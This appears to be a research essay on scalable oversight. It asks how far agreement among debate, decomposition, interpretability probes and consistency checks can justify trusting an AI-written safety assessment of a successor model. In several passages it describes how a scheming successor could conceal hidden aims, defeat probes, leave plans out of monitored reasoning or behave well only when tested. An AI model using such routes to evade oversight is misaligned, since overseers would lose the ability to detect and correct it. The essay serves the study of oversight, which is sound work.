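# Checking AI systems by agreement between independent methods

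## Oversight when nobody can check the answer

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when people cannot reliably judge their work. The work might be a proof too long for any mathematician to follow, a forecast of an event years away, or a report on whether another AI system is safe to release. Ordinary supervision, in which a person marks the output right or wrong, does not work in these cases. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as providing labels, reward signals and critiques that stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

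Researchers have proposed several oversight methods, which are procedures that let people judge an AI system's work by either passing or flagging it. None has a proven record on the work that matters most, because proving a method requires comparing its verdicts with the correct answers, and nobody knows the correct answers for that work. One suggested workaround is triangulation, which means running several quite different methods on the same question and trusting the result more when they agree.

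### What it takes to score a method

Scoring an oversight method is simple in principle. An examiner gives it work of known quality and counts its mistakes. The method can raise a false alarm by flagging sound work, or give a false pass to flawed work. False passes are more dangerous in safety matters because people tend to stop looking after a pass. If the examiner submits 100 sound reports and 100 flawed ones, and the method passes 95 of the sound and 10 of the flawed, it is a fairly good method, with a false-pass rate of 10%. But an examiner who didn't know which reports were flawed would see only 105 passes and 95 flags, and tossing a coin for each report could easily have produced the same split.

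When nobody can check the answer, the examiner no longer has ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the method under test. In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, the examiner first establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified reference copy, and only then plants one known error. The examiner can then check any verdict on the altered copy against a known fact.

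More refined scores need the answer too. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that the usual score can flatter a worthless method. That score is the accuracy of the judge, the person or model that makes the final decision. Suppose the judge simply believes whatever the AI system answers. Current models mostly answer truthfully, so this judge will mostly be right, though no oversight has taken place. Their alternative measures how much better the AI system does by arguing for the truth. They instruct a model to argue for the true answer and note the probability the judge gives that answer, p(true). In a separate run they instruct it to argue for the false answer and note the probability the judge gives to that one, p(false). The agent score difference is then

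log p(true) − log p(false).

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference in natural logarithms is about 0.29, so honesty has a slight advantage. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, which is the right score for a method that does nothing. But nobody can calculate the difference without knowing which answer was true.

### Sandwiching, and where it gives out

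Often the overseer does not know the answer but somebody else does. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed using such cases to test oversight methods, in a design she called sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues worked it out in detail. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight method being tested. They may not consult the specialists or anything the specialists have written. The specialists mark the result at the end.

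Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with the model fixed in advance and existing answer keys in place of live specialists. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of about 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept participants from reading the stories in full. In one condition they worked alone, and in another they could question a chat model with 52 billion parameters.

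| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model outscored both the model alone and their own unaided performance, simply by asking it questions. The groups were small, though. Each began with five people, and the team dropped one from each who had outscored the model unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which an overseer of a superhuman system would not. The weighted vote was overconfident as well. When its confidence reached the maximum of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The team could measure that overconfidence only because it had the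 answer key.

Researchers still use the sandwiching design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses weak supervisors who lack the expertise to specify or verify a piece of software, and measures success by the gap between what they get out of a strong model and what experts would get. This measure works only while the experts are better than the model. Bowman and colleagues hope that by the time a model outperforms every expert, the experiments will have produced techniques trustworthy enough to use without experts. This extrapolates from questions with known answers to questions without them, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that methods that score well may work only where ground truth exists.

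There can be questions that no single expert can answer well before superhuman AI arrives, because experts are narrow. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still know that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial knowledge. For each question with K options, a specialist rules out one wrong option, chosen at random. A system of accuracy A avoids the excluded option whenever it is right, and also when it picks one of the other K − 2 wrong options. If q is the share of questions on which it avoids the excluded option, then A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options, a system that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time is right 70% of the time. At that accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many labels as ordinary answers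 would for the same precision. It works on multiple-choice questions whose options fall to different specialties. It doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, because anyone who can rule out one answer already knows the other.

### The case of the successor model

Current plans for AI safety research centre on a yes-or-no question of that kind. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out a plan in which AI agents and human researchers study the next, more capable generation of agents before its release. Their work ends in what the paper calls an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. As the agents improve, they write more of the assessment themselves. *How do we (more) safely defer to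 AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the last stage of this process, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors.

An AI system might write a long assessment, full of experiments, concluding that its more capable successor has no hidden aims. People must then decide whether to believe it, and the danger is that the conclusion is false.

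The decisive test would be to observe the successor in a situation where it could do serious harm, but the assessment is meant to prevent that situation. Observing it in harmless situations is safe but reveals little, since a system with no hidden aims and one waiting for an opportunity would both behave well. Researchers therefore rely on proxies. They use honesty tests, studies of "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to have a given fault), and inspections of the successor's internal states. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about how the successor would behave in a dangerous situation.

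The difficulty of that judgement predates AI. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) compares hidden properties of AI systems with psychological constructs such as intelligence, which a tester can only infer from performance. An intelligence test that works well on people gives a dog a score of zero, even though the dog has some intelligence. Similarly, an honesty test that works on today's models may not work on their successors.

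Most sciences survive bad judgement because later results expose it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety assessment lacks this safeguard, because an overly optimistic assessment leads to release and the error may be discovered only when it causes a catastrophe. Under the plan, the released model also helps assess the next one. They suggest rehearsing on questions with known answers, such as tasks that experts can mark or research problems solved after the agents' training data ends. These rehearsals are a form of sandwiching, or something close to it, and have the same limit.

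### Four methods

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) notes that scalable oversight methods usually exploit some structure in the problem. For instance, the problem may break into parts, or checking an answer may be easier than producing one. Four of these methods recur below, each with its own weaknesses.

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a zero-sum game. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the paper's example of counting prime numbers shows why a weak judge might be enough. One debater states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many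 lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false too, and the opponent points to that half. The first debater has to split it again, and so on, until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In the safety assessment, one debater defends the conclusion that the successor has no hidden aims, the other attacks it, and the assessment passes if the judge sides with the defender. The judge may also be a weaker model, but in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate with weighted voting raised the accuracy of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no voting scheme significantly improved the accuracy of groups of model judges.

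Decomposition breaks a hard question into easier ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes one version, in which less powerful systems answer the simpler questions, a person combines their answers into a guess at the hard one, and that guess is used to train a more powerful system, which can then answer simpler questions in the next round. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) introduced this training loop for tasks that an expert can break down but cannot solve directly. When decomposition is used as a check, the result depends on whoever answers the sub-questions and on the rule that combines the answers. The simplest rule, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses as an illustration, accepts the original claim if every supporting sub-claim is correct. For the safety assessment, the sub-questions might include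 whether a given honesty test ran as described, or how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the successor. The assessment passes if the combined answers support its conclusion.

Interpretability researchers examine the successor itself rather than the text of the assessment. A neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier they train to recognise from these numbers alone whether some condition holds, such as whether the model is stating something it internally represents as false. The researchers either judge the results themselves or apply a threshold they fixed beforehand. The assessment passes if they find no sign of a concealed objective.

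Consistency checks put related questions to a system and test whether the answers fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, designed them for systems whose individual answers nobody can check. Each check pairs a relation between inputs with a relation that must then hold between the correct outputs, and both are simple enough for a person to verify. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell which. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far above human level, by rotating or mirroring 200,000 positions without pawns, which does not change who is winning. In 0.6% of cases the program's evaluation shifted by more than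 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a deliberate search for bad cases found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The rule determines whether the answers are consistent, so no judge has to weigh arguments. An overseer could ask the system that wrote the assessment how likely the successor is to deceive its users when writing code, and how likely it is to deceive them at all. The second figure must not be lower than the first. Passing a check means only that the questions turned up no contradiction.

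### The proposal

Triangulation means trusting an answer more when several different methods agree on it. Triangulating the assessment of the successor would mean holding a debate on the assessment's conclusion, breaking the assessment into sub-questions, searching the successor's internal states, and testing the author's answers for contradictions. If the assessment passes all four checks, people would believe it more than if it had passed only one. The reasoning is that a false conclusion would have to get past every method, and methods that work differently should fail in different cases.

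Doctors reason this way about a patient with chest pain. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, while a blood test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. An error in one test, such as a badly placed electrode or a mix-up in the laboratory, doesn't affect the other, so when both point to a heart attack the doctor is much surer than after either alone. Running the blood test twice on the same mislabelled tube would also produce agreement, but that agreement would not be evidence about the patient's heart.

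AI evaluation already uses arguments of this form. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) defends a measuring instrument with four checks and acknowledges that none is decisive in isolation. It also acknowledges that a determined sceptic could still hold that the process that built the instrument had merely learned to produce reassuring signs. Only a separate study with human raters, independent of how the instrument was built, would fully answer that objection. Researchers could run such a study by recruiting people, but they have no equivalent way to check the successor's hidden aims.

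Whether triangulation can replace the missing study depends on how strong the evidence is when imperfect methods agree. The doctor can estimate this because hospitals have learned from many past patients how often each test is wrong. Nobody has a similar record of how often the four methods are wrong about hidden aims.

Checking by agreement also depends on whether the two methods are independent enough for their agreement to count. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares four kinds of verdict on the same runs of AI agents. One came from an alarm and another from the "oracle", the check that decides whether a run failed. These two flagged 161 runs in common, compared with about 93 expected if they had flagged runs independently. The extra overlap is hardly surprising, because the alarm was trained on outcomes.

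Overseers also need to know how to interpret disagreement. In the same comparison, a third check, which looked for failures of support, flagged 117 runs, and the oracle passed 71 of them. Those 71 could be false alarms or faults that the oracle cannot detect.

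## How much agreement between imperfect methods is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement adds to the probability that the work is sound. It starts with the probability before any checks and adjusts it according to how often a method passes sound work and how often it passes flawed work.

Suppose people initially think the assessment of the successor model is as likely to be sound as flawed, and each oversight method passes sound work with probability 0.9 and flawed work with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 such assessments, 500 would be sound and 500 flawed. One method would pass 450 of the sound ones and 100 of the flawed ones, so an assessment that passes is sound with probability 450/550, or about 0.82.

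The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. It is the probability that sound work passes divided by the probability that flawed work passes, here 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 4.5, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82.

A second pass multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, but only if the two methods are conditionally independent. This means that the flawed assessments that slipped past one method are no more likely than other flawed assessments to slip past the other, and that the same holds for false alarms on sound ones. The second method then passes 405 of the 450 sound assessments and 20 of the 100 flawed ones, which gives 405/425, or 0.95. A third leaves about 365 sound and 4 flawed, which gives 0.99. For n passes the formula is

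P(sound | n passes) = 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ).

The starting odds matter a good deal. If people had initially thought that only one such assessment in ten was sound, two passes would raise their confidence that an assessment was sound to 0.69, and three would raise it to 0.91.

Conditionally independent methods still agree more often than unrelated ones would. Each of these methods passes 55% of all assessments, so two unrelated methods with that pass rate would both pass about 30%. These two both pass 42.5%, because both respond to whether the work is sound. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't mean that something is wrong with the methods.

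Safety engineers have sometimes used a simpler rule, which is to multiply the doubts that each argument leaves. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) suggest calling two arguments independent if each alone gives 90% confidence in a claim and the two together give 99%, but they add that real arguments are unlikely to be independent in this way. Bayes' rule gives a lower figure even when the evidence is conditionally independent. From even odds, two arguments that each justify 90% confidence alone justify 98.8% together. If people were already 80% confident before they heard either argument, the two together justify only 95.3%. Multiplying the doubts still gives 99% because it counts that initial confidence twice.

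### When every method misses the same flaws

Now suppose that 10% of flawed assessments have a flaw that no method can detect, so that every method passes them. This is a shared blind spot. The methods might all rely on the same language model, for instance. Each method's overall false-pass rate stays at 0.2, so its rate on the other 90% of flawed assessments, f, must satisfy

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × f = 0.2,

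which gives f = 1/9. If the methods are independent outside the blind spot, a flawed assessment passes n of them with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ, and

P(sound | n passes) = 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ).

The table follows 1,000 assessments through this calculation. The three middle columns count the assessments that have passed every method so far.

| Methods, all passing | Sound | Ordinary flaws | Blind-spot flaws | Confidence | Confidence with no blind spot |
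|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 405 | 5.6 | 50 | 0.879 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 364.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.878 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.07 | 50 | 0.868 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 174 | almost none | 50 | 0.777 | above 0.999 |

The second method is worth adding because it removes most of the ordinary flaws. The third finds only five more flawed assessments and raises false alarms on about 40 sound ones. The 50 blind-spot flaws pass every method, so they make up a growing share of the flaws that remain.

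A flawed assessment that has already passed two methods passes the third with probability 0.911, because its flaw is very likely a blind-spot flaw. A sound one passes with probability 0.9, so the third pass is weak evidence that the assessment is flawed. An assessment with a blind-spot flaw is certain to pass four methods, while a sound one passes all four only 66% of the time. After 22 passes, confidence that the assessment is sound drops below one half, its level before any checks.

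The third method can still be useful. If people accept an assessment only when every method passes it, adding a third method cuts the number of flawed assessments they accept from 111 per thousand to 101. It also leads them to reject 81 more sound ones per thousand. An overseer who cares only about avoiding flawed assessments might accept that trade-off. But an assessment that has passed all three methods deserves no more trust than one that has passed two.

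Confidence falls because the methods sometimes flag sound work. If they never did, each further pass would raise confidence towards a limit of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.909. Adding methods cannot raise this limit, because a unanimous pass from methods that share a blind spot covering a fraction b of flawed work has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/b. Getting from even odds to 99% confidence would require a blind spot covering less than about 1% of flawed work. At exactly 1%, with the same error rates as before, confidence peaks at 0.983 with four methods and then declines as more are added.

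Scoring each method separately would not reveal the blind spot, because each method passes 90% of sound work and 20% of flawed work with or without it. The blind spot changes only how often the methods pass the same flawed work, and measuring that requires work already known to be flawed.

### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before it came up for AI. Testing can never fully establish that the software in a nuclear plant's protection system is reliable enough, so assessors sometimes require two different arguments, called legs, for the same claim. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B power station, which Bloomfield and Littlewood mention, used a two-legged argument about the software of its Primary Protection System.

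Each leg combines evidence with assumptions. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, the software handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands, provided that the tests resemble real operation. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that proviso, and assume the worst when it is false, their doubt roughly doubles:

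0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02.

More tests would shrink the first term but not the second. A second leg with different assumptions is meant to address the second term.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how well this succeeds. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts bear directly on which others, with probabilities attached. The claim is again that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands. One leg is testing, in which an oracle decides whether each output was correct. The other is verification, a proof that the program does what its specification requires. The network has these parts:

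- The specification may be correct or incorrect. This bears on how reliable the system is, on whether the oracle is correct, and on whether verification succeeds.
- The system's true failure rate bears on both the tests and the verification.
- The oracle bears on the test results only.

To be cautious, they assume that testing with an incorrect oracle never reveals a failure and that any system passes verification against an incorrect specification. Each method can therefore pass a faulty system that the other might catch, and when the oracle and the specification are both wrong, both methods pass it.

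The value of agreement between two methods depends heavily on how often they are wrong together. In one calculation, the engineers are 80% sure of the specification, verification against a correct specification never errs, and the system passes both the verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt about the claim is 0.00022 if the test oracle, which judges the test results, is always right when the specification is wrong. It is 0.098, more than 400 times as large, if the oracle is always wrong in that case.

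In their more favourable example, which they call reasonably plausible, verification alone and testing alone each leave a doubt of 0.12, and together they leave 0.045, a little over a third as much. But the example's joint probabilities favour the argument. The oracle is correct in 71% of the cases where the specification is wrong and in only 38% of the cases where it is right, so the two assumptions tend to fail in different cases. (The text describes the association as positive, but the printed probabilities make it negative.) If the association were equally strong but positive, the same formula would give a doubt of about 0.09, a reduction of only a quarter. In another of their examples, where the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together, verification alone leaves 0.12, testing alone 0.074, and both together 0.062.

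Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good news does harm. Testing can do so alone. With one set of starting beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence in the claim from 0.996 to 0.668, because so long a run of successes suggests that the oracle is missing failures. The more surprising case involves two legs that each raise confidence when used separately:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
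|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Verification succeeds | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests, no failures | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

An engineer who had only the test results would be almost certain, but would become roughly ninety times more doubtful after learning that the system had also passed verification.

The mechanism is the same as in the table of passing methods. In this example the engineer thinks the system is very unlikely to be perfect, and verification against a correct specification passes almost nothing except perfect systems. Against an incorrect specification, every system passes. A successful verification is therefore much more likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the engineer's probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.0003 to nearly 0.04. Because a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, this also undermines the tests. The engineer now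 has more reason to suspect that the oracle did not properly check the 10,006 clean results.

The same could happen when assessing the successor. Suppose the people running a debate and the people inspecting the model's internal states share a mistaken idea of what a hidden aim looks like. A dangerous successor would then pass both checks. If honest successors passed both only occasionally, passing both would be a reason to re-examine that shared idea.

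Littlewood and Wright found the case by numerical search and concede that some of its starting beliefs look unrealistic, particularly the near-certainty that the specification is correct. They could not find the reverse case, in which adding tests to a successful verification lowers confidence, and suspect it is impossible in their model. They describe their results as being about "what might happen, rather than what will happen" when real experts judge real systems.

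They also prove that the reverse case cannot arise when the claim is that the system never fails. A perfect system cannot fail a correctly judged test, and an incorrect oracle in their model reports no failures, so if the claim is true, the test is certain to find no failures. The claim that a model has no hidden aims seems similar, but the proof requires a check that never raises a false alarm, so it does not apply to a probe that sometimes flags harmless models.

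### The dispute over varied evidence

Philosophers of science have argued about the same question more generally. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly. For example, measuring the speed of light with two different clocks should be more convincing than measuring it twice with the same clock. The philosopher John Earman called the thesis a truism of scientific methodology. Triangulation relies on it, so exceptions to the thesis matter when checking AI systems by agreement.

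Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to the variety of evidence thesis in 2002 and 2003. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) describes their model alongside its successors. In the model, a source reports that a hypothesis is true or false, and the source is reliable with probability ρ. A reliable source is always right, while an unreliable one is a randomiser that reports "true" with probability a whatever the facts are. Bovens and Hartmann used the model to ask whether two reports of "true" confirm the hypothesis more if they come from separate sources than if they come from one source used twice.

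Two positive reports from one source can be stronger evidence than one report each from two separate sources. This happens, for example, if each source has a 10% chance of being reliable and otherwise reports "true" 10% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. For one source used twice, the probability of two positive reports is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 if it is false. For two separate sources, the probabilities are (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1)² = 0.0361 and (0.9 × 0.1)² = 0.0081. Starting from even odds, two positive reports raise confidence to 0.92 with one source but only 0.82 with two.

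In this model, a working source is always right and a broken one reports at random. Two positive reports from one source can be stronger evidence for a claim than one from each of two sources. A broken source that rarely reports "true" would hardly ever do so twice, so two such reports are good evidence that the source works. One positive report from each of two sources does less to establish that either works. Repetition beats variety whenever (1 − a)(1 − ρ) exceeds one half, where a is the probability that a broken source reports "true" and ρ is the prior probability that a source works. This requires that a source is more likely broken than not, and that a broken source reports "false" more often than "true".

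*The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau, 2013) objects to modelling a broken instrument as a randomiser, arguing that it is biased in one direction and gives the same answer every time. With the same 10% figures, a second positive report from the same source then adds nothing, because a broken source that has reported "true" once is certain to do so again. Confidence stays at 0.68, whereas two separate sources still raise it to 0.82. In general, the likelihood ratio for two fully independent sources is the square of the ratio for one source used twice, so the thesis always holds for that comparison.

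Sources can also be partly independent. Two laboratories may use different equipment but share a background theory, which partly links their reliability. Claveau modeled this with a number δ, which is 0 when the sources are either both reliable or both unreliable and 1 when they are fully independent. If each source is reliable with probability ρ, both are reliable with probability ρ^(1+δ), which falls from ρ to ρ² as δ rises. For some settings of the model, making the sources slightly more independent lowered confidence in the result they agreed on. This happened only when each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and one could reasonably reply that nobody should use such sources anyway.

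Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that this reply does not save the thesis. They distinguish reports from sources whose reliability is independent from reports on different consequences of the hypothesis. In one example, a single source is 75% likely to be reliable, and the hypothesis starts at even odds. Each testable consequence occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises confidence in the hypothesis to 79%. A second positive report from the same source leaves confidence at 79% if it concerns the same consequence, but lowers it to 67% if it concerns a different one.

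The additional evidence lowers confidence even though it is positive. Two consequences that each occur a third of the time are unlikely to occur together, even if the hypothesis is true, whereas a source biased towards positive reports would always report both. The probability that the source has this bias rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report and 0.67 after the second. This is another case where a shared blind spot makes unanimous reports more likely than the truth does, even though the source was fairly trustworthy to begin with. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. In the worst of their comparisons, more variety helps in about three quarters of the possible settings.

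Landes criticized the results on partial independence. Claveau's measure sometimes produces negative probabilities. If a source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable, and unreliable sources are biased towards "true" 90% of the time, then at δ = 0.2 the probability that one source is reliable and the other is biased towards "true" is about −0.03%. In models with only one kind of unreliability, the problem is instead that changing δ also changes how reliable each source is, so the comparison does not hold other things equal and does not test the thesis.

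Landes instead varies dependence linearly. The probability that both sources are reliable becomes ρ + λ(ρ² − ρ), where λ goes from 0 for fully dependent sources to 1 for independent ones, and the probabilities of the other combinations change in the same proportion. With this measure, the exceptions in Claveau's model disappear. In the other models, the thesis fails only where it already failed when comparing one source with two independent ones.

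This repair is only partial. Some of the curves that produced exceptions never went negative. Landes sets these aside because they stray too far from a straight line, which will not persuade everyone. The analysis covers only two reports and one alternative measure. The fall from 0.79 to 0.67 also still stands, because Claveau and Grenier obtained it by comparing one consequence with two fully separate ones, without using δ. Landes claims only that partial independence is not yet a problem for the thesis, and accepts that earlier exceptions stand.

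Osimani and Landes's *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* describes a model that changes both kinds of source. The reliable source sometimes makes mistakes, as any real experiment does. The unreliable source leans towards positive reports, as a study paid for by a drug's manufacturer might, but still responds somewhat to the facts. They developed the model fully in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), where they object that Bovens and Hartmann's approach never treats a long run of agreeing reports from one instrument as too good to be true.

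The thesis still fails in this model, but only if the leaning source has a higher ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate than the reliable one. This condition is narrow. In the oversight figures used earlier, the reliable method passes 90% of sound work and 20% of flawed work, a ratio of 4.5. If the lenient method passes all sound work, repetition wins only when the lenient method passes between 20% and 22% of flawed work, barely more than the reliable one does. At 21%, with an even chance that the method in use is the lenient kind, the advantage of repetition is about one part in ten thousand.

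| Model | Reliable source | Unreliable source | When one source used twice beats two separate ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bovens and Hartmann | Always right | Guesses at random | When (1 − a)(1 − ρ) is above one half |
| Claveau | Always right | Gives the same answer every time | Never |
| Osimani and Landes | Sometimes wrong | Leans towards "true" but responds to the facts | Only if the leaning source discriminates better |

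### Which model fits an AI judge

The judge in a debate, or the model that answers the sub-questions in a decomposition, is a source in this sense, and a positive report is a pass. Bovens and Hartmann's reliable source never makes mistakes, and neither does Claveau's, but nobody has an AI judge that is always right.

Only some of a language model's errors are random. Those arise because the model samples its wording, and repeating the question averages them out. Errors that come from what training has made the model treat as convincing will recur each time. Such shared errors would explain why voting did not help the model judges in the debate experiments described earlier, but so would judges that were little better than chance.

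Osimani and Landes's model therefore seems the best fit of the three for a judge that sees different evidence each time, such as the transcripts of separate debates on the same assessment. Suppose the judge is equally likely to be reliable, passing 90% of sound work and 20% of flawed work as before, or lenient, passing all sound work and 60% of flawed work. One pass raises confidence that the work is sound from 0.5 to 0.70. A second pass from the same judge raises it to 0.82, and a second pass from a different judge, whose leniency is independent of the first's, raises it to 0.85. Changing the judge helps, but less than one might expect from triangulation.

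If the same judge rereads the same transcript, Claveau's model fits better, since a judge with a settled bias will give the same verdict again and the second reading adds almost no evidence. Claveau and Grenier's example is a warning about decomposition in particular. If one judge answers twenty sub-questions about the successor and finds every answer reassuring, the overseer should ask how often an honest assessment would produce twenty reassuring answers.

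All of these philosophical models treat a source's reliability as unrelated to whether the hypothesis is true, so a clock is no more likely to be broken when the theory it tests is false. This assumption fails for a successor that conceals its aims, because concealment makes the checks less reliable in just those cases where the conclusion is false. Littlewood and Wright's network is closer to the problem, because in it a wrong specification makes the system more likely to be unsafe and also makes verification certain to pass it. A realistic model of the four methods would include the lenient judge in a network of that kind, and would need an estimate of how often the methods' assumptions fail together.

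## What makes two methods independent

Overseers cannot measure conditional independence for hidden aims, but they know how each method works and what part it played in training the system. People therefore tend to use those facts to argue that methods are independent, and the word "independent" has come to mean three different things. One is the conditional independence of verdicts, which the formula for n passes assumes.

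People also call two methods independent when they rest on different assumptions. A probe works only if the successor represents a deceptive plan internally in much the same way as the models researchers trained the probe on. A debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can follow the explanation. Either assumption could be false while the other is true, so the methods would fail for different reasons. Layered safeguards depend on the same idea. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, and monitors, which look for unsafe behaviour in its reasoning and actions. A sandbox fails through a hole in its software, whereas a monitor may fail because the model leaves its plan out of its written reasoning.

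In the remaining sense, a method is independent of the work only if nobody trained or selected the work to pass it. If developers trained the successor until the probe stopped firing, or kept whichever draft of the assessment the debate judge liked best, the work was almost bound to pass. The method then loses its value as a check, even though it has not changed.

Two methods can rest on different assumptions and still give correlated verdicts, because a successor capable enough to fool a judge may also be capable enough to defeat a probe. Training can also remove independence that two methods had at first. In the earlier example, two conditionally independent methods both passed 20 of the 500 flawed assessments. If the developers discard everything that either method flags, those 20 are the only flawed assessments left. Running the same two methods again would pass all 20 and provide no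 new evidence.

### Three hard cases

An overseer might give two copies of one model different prompts, asking one to read the assessment as a statistician and the other to read it as a security expert. The prompts direct attention to different parts of the text, so the copies may catch different mistakes. But the same weights produce both verdicts, so agreement between the copies is worth little more than a second reading by one judge. If the developers trained the assessment's author to satisfy one copy, the other has probably lost its value as a check too, since work that satisfies a model under one prompt will mostly satisfy it under another.

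Two models from different companies are a better pair. Their weights differ, and the developer has probably not trained the author to satisfy the outside model. But companies train on much of the same public text, so researchers have to measure how often the models make the same mistakes. Both models also read the same document, so neither is likely to notice if its author left out an unfavourable experiment.

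The third case is one model checked by two techniques, such as when researchers examine a successor model with a probe and with honesty tests. The probe uses the model's internal activations and the honesty tests use its answers, so their assumptions are quite different. However, researchers may well collect both kinds of data in the same test sessions. If the successor can tell a test from real use and has no active deceptive plan during tests, both techniques will miss the deception for the same reason.

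OpenAI's outside assessors are only partly independent of one another. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce on 16 November 2026. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models, while Apollo Research will study training, safety tests and internal use to see whether models could covertly work against their developers. The four organisations use different techniques, but all rely on access that OpenAI grants, such as model checkpoints, training data and conversations with staff. If what OpenAI provides is incomplete, the four reports could agree and all be wrong.

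Apollo's terms deal with part of this problem. Apollo may publish a finding that rests on employee discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. Two of the four claims Apollo will assess are also not fully independent: that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If the second claim is false, a record with no attempts in it is weak evidence that there were none.

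### Robustness and Perrin's number

Philosophers of science call a result robust when people have reached it by many different means, and they have argued for decades about what "different" has to mean. The biologist Richard Levins gave an early account in 1966. Every mathematical model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so he proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways and trusting what they all imply. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One such result is the Volterra principle that a poison that kills both predators and prey leaves more prey and fewer predators. The earliest models that implied it were very simple, but later models that allowed for predators that get full, prey that hide and animals that learn also implied it.

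The philosopher William Wimsatt used probability to argue for combining methods that fail independently of one another. If each of n methods misleads with probability p, all of them mislead at once with probability pⁿ, which is 0.008 for three methods with p = 0.2. Wimsatt concluded that adding methods always increases reliability. Schupbach sets out and criticises this argument in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*. Schupbach explains its appeal by comparing a chain of reasoning, which is no stronger than its weakest link, with a web of independent lines, which is at least as strong as its strongest line.

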